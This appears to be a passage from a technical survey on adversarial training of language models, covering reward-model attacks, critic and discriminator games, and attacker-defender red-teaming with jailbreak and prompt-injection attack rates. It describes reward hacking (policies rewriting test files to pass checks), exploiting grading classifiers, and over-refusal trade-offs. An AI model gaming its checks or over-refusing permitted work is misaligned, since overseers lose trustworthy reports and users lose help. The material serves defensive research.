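Training against one kind of attack may not help against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured this for a three-billion-parameter reward model. In three of their attacks, a program edits a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one, with up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidates per round. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The combined training in the last row also slightly perturbs the model's internal representation of tokens.

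| Reward model trained on | Misspellings and moved words | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Misspellings and moved words | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Token swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

No training method did much to stop plausible word swaps, although the combination raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83. Some of the successful attacks may be harmless, since the test doesn't check whether dozens of word swaps turned a bad response into a better one.

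The combined training did help with RLHF. Tamber and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter model using reward models with and without this training, and another language model compared the resulting policies. It preferred the policy trained with the robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 40% to 43%, with ties in the rest. The preferred policy had also drifted less from its starting point. A reward model can thus be better for training even if a determined attacker still beats it most of the time. The policy in RLHF is a weaker attacker because it is limited by a KL penalty and the number of training steps.

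### Critics that have to find a real fault

*RLAC* (2025) replaces the reward model with a critic and a validator. For example, a generator writes a biography, and the critic picks the statement it predicts is most likely to be false. The validator checks only that statement against Wikipedia. The critic wins if the statement is false, and otherwise the generator wins. For code, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail.

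A response is fully correct only if it passes every possible check. If $R(y,c)$ is 1 when response $y$ passes check $c$ and 0 when it fails, the response passes everything exactly when the smallest $R(y,c)$ is 1. Letting a critic $\kappa$ search for that smallest value gives the game

$$\max_\pi\min_\kappa\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid y)}\big[R(y,c)\big].$$

The critic sees the generator's response before choosing a check, so the critic's dominant strategy is to name a check that the response fails whenever there is one. The generator's best strategy against such a critic is to maximize its chance of making no mistakes. Because of the validator, this critic wins only when the fault is real, whereas Bob could win by bluffing in the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

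The game can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. The share of correct statements in eight-sentence biographies by an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every statement reached 87% with 5.7 times as many checks. But the critic was far from playing its dominant strategy. Late in training, the generators still made an average of three to five false statements per biography, so a perfect critic would have won almost every round, yet about 60% of the statements the critic challenged were true.

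Training the critic mattered for both biographies and code. With a smaller model's critic held fixed, the generator learned to write biographies with about five fewer statements, though the share of correct statements was about as high (82.5%, against 81.7% with a trained critic). The payoff doesn't prevent this, since a vague biography with no mistakes wins every round. In code, a fixed critic's rate of finding real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while a trained critic's stayed above 39%. The validator mattered even more, since replacing its verdicts with random ones left the biographies slightly worse than before training.

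### Discriminators that learn from demonstrations

Many tasks have no validator but plenty of good examples. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which adapts the GAN to decision making. A discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behavior from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its behavior as the expert's.

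Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine this idea with an automatic check of correctness. Their policy earns nothing if its response fails the check. If it passes, the reward is $D(y)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. Suppose demonstrations follow a distribution $\rho$, and consider only the policy's correct responses, with distribution $\pi$. The best discriminator is $D(y)=\rho(y)/(\rho(y)+\pi(y))$, and against it the policy's average reward for a correct response is

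$$\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)\rho(y)}{\pi(y)+\rho(y)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\rho(y))^2}{\pi(y)+\rho(y)}.$$

This is largest when the two distributions are identical, and the discriminator can then do no better than toss a coin. The overall reward multiplies this quantity by the share of responses that pass the check, so a policy of limited ability may give up some resemblance to the demonstrations in order to be correct more often. (The game isn't exactly zero-sum, because the discriminator minimizes a logarithmic loss while the policy maximizes $D$ itself.)

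In a bug-fixing task, this training raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. A KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for the discriminator. In story writing, even the strongest penalty Damani and colleagues tried left the stories less like human ones.

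### What matching the demonstrations guarantees

A policy that matches the demonstrations also copies their faults. Damani and colleagues tested reward hacking with arithmetic puzzles in which a model could pass the check by rewriting the test file. About 10% of the demonstrations did this. Policies trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time, whatever the KL penalty, and adding the discriminator reduced the rate to 1%.

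This cheating rate is lower than the equilibrium rate. If a policy cheats half the time, the best discriminator gives cheating a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or about 0.17, and honest solutions a score of 0.64, so the policy should cheat less. But if it cheats only 1% of the time, cheating is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's output. Cheating then scores 0.91 and honesty 0.48, so the policy should cheat more. The scores are equal only when the policy cheats 10% of the time, as the demonstrations do. The low rate in the experiment means that the trained discriminator had not reached its best response, and some of the cheating might have returned with better convergence.

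The policy also learns to match only what is in the discriminator's input. Damani and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of that input and, for stories, replace the text with a summary of plot, style and tone. When the discriminator received the full text instead, it relied mostly on length, and story length swung up and down during training. Leaving out irrelevant details makes training more stable, but the discriminator then places no constraint on whatever was left out.

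In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) remove the correctness check altogether. A language model acts as the discriminator and sees only final answers. Its estimate is the policy's only reward for a properly formatted response. On four-digit multiplication, this method did as well as training directly on correctness. On a version of the arithmetic puzzles, after 4,000 steps, it did better than training on correctness when the discriminator had 32 billion parameters. An earlier method, RARO, used one model as both policy and critic, and Bou and colleagues note that it was less accurate than direct training on correctness.

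Multiplication suits this method because each question has a single right answer. If the reference answers are correct and the judge can recognize a wrong product, matching the reference answers means being correct. A judge that checked only the number of digits and the last digit would accept wrong answers that got those right. Consistent with this, Bou and colleagues found that larger judges give better training signals.

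The hardest task was to write a research grant's abstract from its title. Scientists had more trouble telling the policy's abstracts from real ones than they did with abstracts by leading language models. But success on this task only means that an abstract is plausible. It can pass for a real one even if the proposed experiment wouldn't work, because neither the judge nor the policy receives any information about how the research turned out.

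### Retraining the reward model on new responses

In ordinary RLHF, developers train the reward model first, then optimize the policy against it. Many then collect human judgments of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and repeat the process. Each model is now updated in response to the other's latest version, which can produce the same cycles as in matching pennies.

Suppose a policy can give good answers worth 1 point, or use one of two tricks, X and Y, worth nothing. The reward model correctly scores everything in its training data, but gives 2 points to any trick that isn't in the data. Its original data contain only good answers. The table shows what the policy does if the developers retrain the reward model on the original data plus only the latest responses, and what it does if they also keep all earlier responses.

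| Round | Latest responses only | All responses so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trick X | Trick X |
| 2 | Trick Y | Trick Y |
| 3 | Trick X | Good answers |
| 4 | Trick Y | Good answers |

If each reward model is trained only on the latest responses, the policy never gives a good answer again, although every reward model is accurate on its own training data. Training on all the responses so far solves the problem after one round per trick, but a language model may have a very large number of tricks. Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks from earlier rounds to avoid this problem, and Bou and colleagues show their judge some of the policy's old responses in their grant-writing experiment.

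Training could also treat the policy as a leader that takes the retraining into account, an arrangement that appears in the survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\phi(\theta)$ for the reward model that results from retraining on its responses, the gradient of the policy's average reward has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[r_{\phi}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_{\phi(\theta)}(y)\big].$$

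The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely, as in ordinary training. The second part, which ordinary training leaves out, accounts for how a change in the policy would change the scores. In the example, a leader would give good answers from the start, because either trick would gain it nothing after retraining.

More generally, suppose people rate the policy's responses, and the retrained reward model gives those responses the right average score. The leader's objective is then the average human rating, so the leader no longer gains from the reward model's errors. It can still gain from the raters' errors, and from limited data if it uses a trick too rarely for people to notice. If it uses a trick once in 10,000 responses and people rate 1,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that they never see it. The second part of the gradient is also hard to estimate, because that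 requires predicting how people would rate responses from a policy that doesn't exist yet.

Even when retraining settles down, the reward model needs to be right only about the responses the policy gives. Suppose the policy could give excellent answers worth 3 points, but the reward model wrongly scores them at 0. The policy never gives them, so people never rate them and the mistake remains. A pessimistic reward would keep the policy away from both tricks in the example, but it would make this mistake more likely because it gives low scores to all unfamiliar responses, including excellent ones.

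## Training a model against a red-team attacker

A policy can also face an opponent that searches for prompts on which the policy fails and leaves the reward model alone. This is red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get help that the model should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else.

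### The equilibrium theorem

The safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam, the attacker-defender method of Liu and colleagues, has a short proof. Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the defender's average score when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$, with refusals scoring 0. If $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt $x$,

$$V(x,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\text{refuse})\;=\;0.$$

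The left-hand inequality holds because the attacker can't lower the score by sending $x$ every time. The middle one holds because the defender can't gain by refusing everything.

The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists, that the defender can refuse every prompt, and that the attacker can send any prompt. It doesn't require a convex set of strategies or a very large network.

The guarantee also weakens only slightly near equilibrium. If the duality gap is $g$, then by the same steps every prompt's average score is at least $-g$. This bound covers every prompt because the attacker can choose any of them, whereas in debate a small gap limits only the overall share of lies.

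However, the theorem concerns the average over the defender's possible responses. A defender that scores −1 40% of the time and +1 otherwise averages 0.2, which satisfies the theorem. This can happen even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose there are only two prompts. The best response to the first is a refusal, which scores 0, and the best response to the second is a good answer, which scores 1. The defender always refuses the first prompt, but answers the second harmfully 40% of the time and well the other 60%. The attacker sends only the first prompt, because 0 is lower than 0.2. The defender's harmful answers to the second prompt therefore do not lower its score, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

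### A best answer to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out this example by using a stricter equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, players must choose well in every situation, including those that never come up. The defender must therefore give a best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. If it sometimes gave a worse response, it could raise its average score by always giving the best one. Because the defender can refuse, the best response scores at least 0, and so does every response it gives.

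The attacker plays no part in this proof. It decides which prompts the defender sees, but the defender sees each prompt before answering. For any attacker and defender,

$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_A}\Big[\sum_y \pi_D(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_A}\Big[\max_y r(x,y)\Big].$$

A defender that always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt does as well as possible against every attacker, so this strategy is dominant. If there are finitely many prompts and responses, the attacker's best reply is to send the prompt whose highest-scoring response has the lowest score. These two strategies form an equilibrium, and proving that it exists doesn't require a minimax theorem.

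Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues make a similar observation in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) about their game, AdvGame, which includes a KL penalty. If the defender can choose any policy, its optimization problem doesn't depend on the attacker and splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

This argument requires the score to depend only on what the defender can see. In both MAGIC and AdvGame, the attacker rewrites an initial request, and the score depends on whether the original was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewrite. Suppose complying scores 1 if the original was harmless and −1 if it was harmful, while refusing scores 0. Complying then scores better on average only if more than half of the original requests that lead to a given rewrite are harmless, and the attacker can influence that share. Paulus and colleagues reduce this problem by using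 a judge to reject rewrites that change the original meaning.

The argument also requires the defender to choose each answer separately, which a network can't do because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose a defender cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it. It scores 1 for refusing the harmful request or answering the harmless one, and −1 otherwise. This game is matching pennies, so the defender no longer has a dominant strategy, and at equilibrium it refuses half the time. It averages 0 on each prompt, which is all that Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees, but it helps with half of the harmful requests.

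The hard part of red-teaming is therefore to find one set of weights that answers all prompts well. Training corrects the defender's answers only on the prompts used and any others to which those corrections generalize. The attacker helps mainly by supplying prompts that the defender still gets wrong.

### What Self-RedTeam trains

Self-RedTeam uses the same network as attacker and defender, so an update can change both players at once, but an equilibrium means only that neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Liu and colleagues normalize the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

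The rewards also differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains one amount if its response is harmless and loses that amount if it isn't. It gains a second amount if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and loses that amount if it does the opposite. If both amounts are one point, the totals are as follows.

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
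| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A harmful answer to a harmless prompt then scores 0, so a guarantee of at least 0 doesn't rule it out. Making the harmlessness reward larger than the refusal reward solves this, but making it smaller breaks the theorem's assumption, because refusing a harmless prompt would score below 0.

Both roles also earn points for following a required format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the original request's intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra terms as approximate constraints on the players and say that the theorem still applies. But their list of constraints includes not refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender used in the proof. The proof would still work with another permitted defender that scores at least 0 on every prompt, but someone would have to show that the network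 can represent one.

Finally, a response counts as safe if WildGuard, the classifier that supplies the rewards, labels it safe, so the defender could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. To check, Liu and colleagues trained another defender with a different classifier. It did better than the original on eight of eleven measures of safety and compliance, even though WildGuard still graded some of them. Attacks also succeeded less often in tests with unrelated judges, so the improvement was not just reward hacking.

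### Why later methods changed the game

Wen and colleagues use separate networks for attack and defense because they expect the opposing goals to interfere in a shared one. They train one network while freezing the other, then switch. Their attacker needs some preliminary training, because a safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks.

Paulus and colleagues also use separate networks, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe. They also drop the zero-sum payoff, because it rewards the attacker whenever the defender responds badly, even with gibberish. Instead, they reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

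This attacker no longer tries to minimize the defender's score, so the left-hand inequality in the theorem's proof fails. An equilibrium still exists if the players can choose any policy, because the defender has a dominant strategy and the attacker can respond to it. But the attacker gains little by finding prompts that produce gibberish, so training may not fix these failures.

The KL penalty in AdvGame also makes it impossible to guarantee that every response will be safe, because the best policy gives some probability to everything the starting model might say. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 70% of the time and a safe one 30% of the time, and the safe answer's reward is one point higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues use, the best policy still gives the harmful answer about once in 9,400 attempts. Wen and colleagues also train with a KL penalty,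 but their theorem does not include it.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft also trained separate attacker and defender networks in alternation in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They scored several qualities, such as the harm in the defender's response and the attacker's faithfulness to its objective, and normalized each score separately so that none dominated. They trained the attacker alone first. Otherwise, the defender won too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

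### Attack success and over-refusal

All four groups trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response.

| Training method | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after |
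|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 8.5% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | 85.9% | 31.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 85.9% | 21.2% | 99.2% | 88.8% |

All the rows start from the same model, so the first column shows how much the grading differs. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1% for Self-RedTeam's defender and 8.5% for their own. They also used more computation, up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs for Self-RedTeam.

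Models sometimes became safer but much less helpful. When Paulus and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Wen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter defender won 31% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model on general instructions, down from 38% before training.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a model of the same size. Self-play alone reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 74% to 27%, but the model's win rate on general instructions fell from 37% to 21%. Adding supervised training on the original model's own answers restored the win rate to 38%, but attack success rose to 37%.

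### Does the attacker have to learn?

Even if the attacker's main role is to supply practice prompts, a fixed attacker was not enough to match self-play in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With the same supervised training added, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37% after self-play.

In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised the rate from 8.5% to 16.6%. Other design choices mattered more. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing two, and 49.5% when the training examples came from the latest networks instead of networks whose weights were averaged over recent updates.

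Wen and colleagues got a different result. Attacks succeeded less often against the defender they trained with a frozen attacker (12.7%) than against the one they trained with a learning attacker (19.8%). But the first defender answered only 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, another test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5% for the second. In their experiments, the benefit of a learning attacker was a defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

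The attacker also has to keep producing different attacks. The basic payoff doesn't reward variety, because a single prompt that works can be a best response. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender learned to resist each one.

But a learning defender doesn't always prevent this collapse. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its defender was learning too. Two methods for keeping its word choice more random didn't fix this. The rewards had leveled off after about 500 steps, so a developer watching only the rewards could have thought training had succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the narrow attacks explain why 24% of an outside collection of jailbreaks succeeded against their defender,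 compared with 10% against AdvGame's.

### Testing finished defenders with other attacks

Each group except Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested its finished defenders with existing automated methods that adapt their attacks to the defender's replies.

| Defender | Attack method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 14B | X-Teaming, over several turns | 76% | 66% |
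| Wen and colleagues, 7B | X-Teaming, over several turns | 95% | 85% |
| Wen and colleagues, 7B | AutoDAN-turbo | 75% | 55% |
| Paulus and colleagues, 7B | PAIR | 45% | 7% |
| Paulus and colleagues, 7B | GCG | 62% | 25% |

The theorems imply that an equilibrium defender would resist all these attacks, at least on average and as judged by its own reward model. The high remaining rates suggest that the defenders were not close to equilibrium, although the theorems cover only a single exchange and some of the attacks take multiple turns. Yet Liu and colleagues report that their defender was harmless in nearly 100% of games against the attacker it trained with, and Wen and colleagues describe their training as reaching an equilibrium.

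AdvGame's last row shows the effect of limiting the attacker's strategy class. A KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary readable text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately focus on such attacks. Against the same defender, GCG's unreadable attacks succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 11% for AdvGame's own attacker.

### Training new attackers

A model trained to attack can be much more effective than an untrained attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. Given up to five turns, the attacker succeeded on 91% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. It succeeded on 82% to 89% against three smaller models that were not used in its training. Attackers that had only had their safety training removed reached at most 55% against GPT-4.1, so not refusing to write attacks isn't enough to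 match the trained attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses using attacks adapted to them and large amounts of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of those defenses involved training a model on attacks generated in advance. The new attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose reported rate on a fixed set of attacks was 2%. A fourth defense, Data Sentinel, used a detector trained with a minimax objective meant to prepare it for adaptive attacks, but the new attacks bypassed it every time.

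Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where only methods that searched for new attacks during training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. This supports training attacker and defender together. The results also show that automated attackers are a limited test of a defense. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a competition with more than 500 human participants produced a successful attack in every scenario.

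### A much larger attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published experiment of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI trained an attacker using about as much computation as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker mainly uses prompt injections and can test its attacks on the defender before submitting one. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything.

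In smaller experiments, defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it was frozen. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, which is evidence against simple cycling. With only one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses worked better, because an attack that beat one often failed against another. This resembles the population methods used in games, except that the variety is on the defender's side.

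GPT-Red then supplied training attacks for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of its attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. In a separate exercise, where GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to each model, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. In the same scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red had found more successful attacks than human red-teamers.

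The 4% figure is a large improvement on earlier models, but GPT-5.6 had already trained against the attacker's methods, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, defenders that held off earlier adversaries still lost to retrained ones, so retraining GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. The average could also be low even if the attack works every time in a few scenarios. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".
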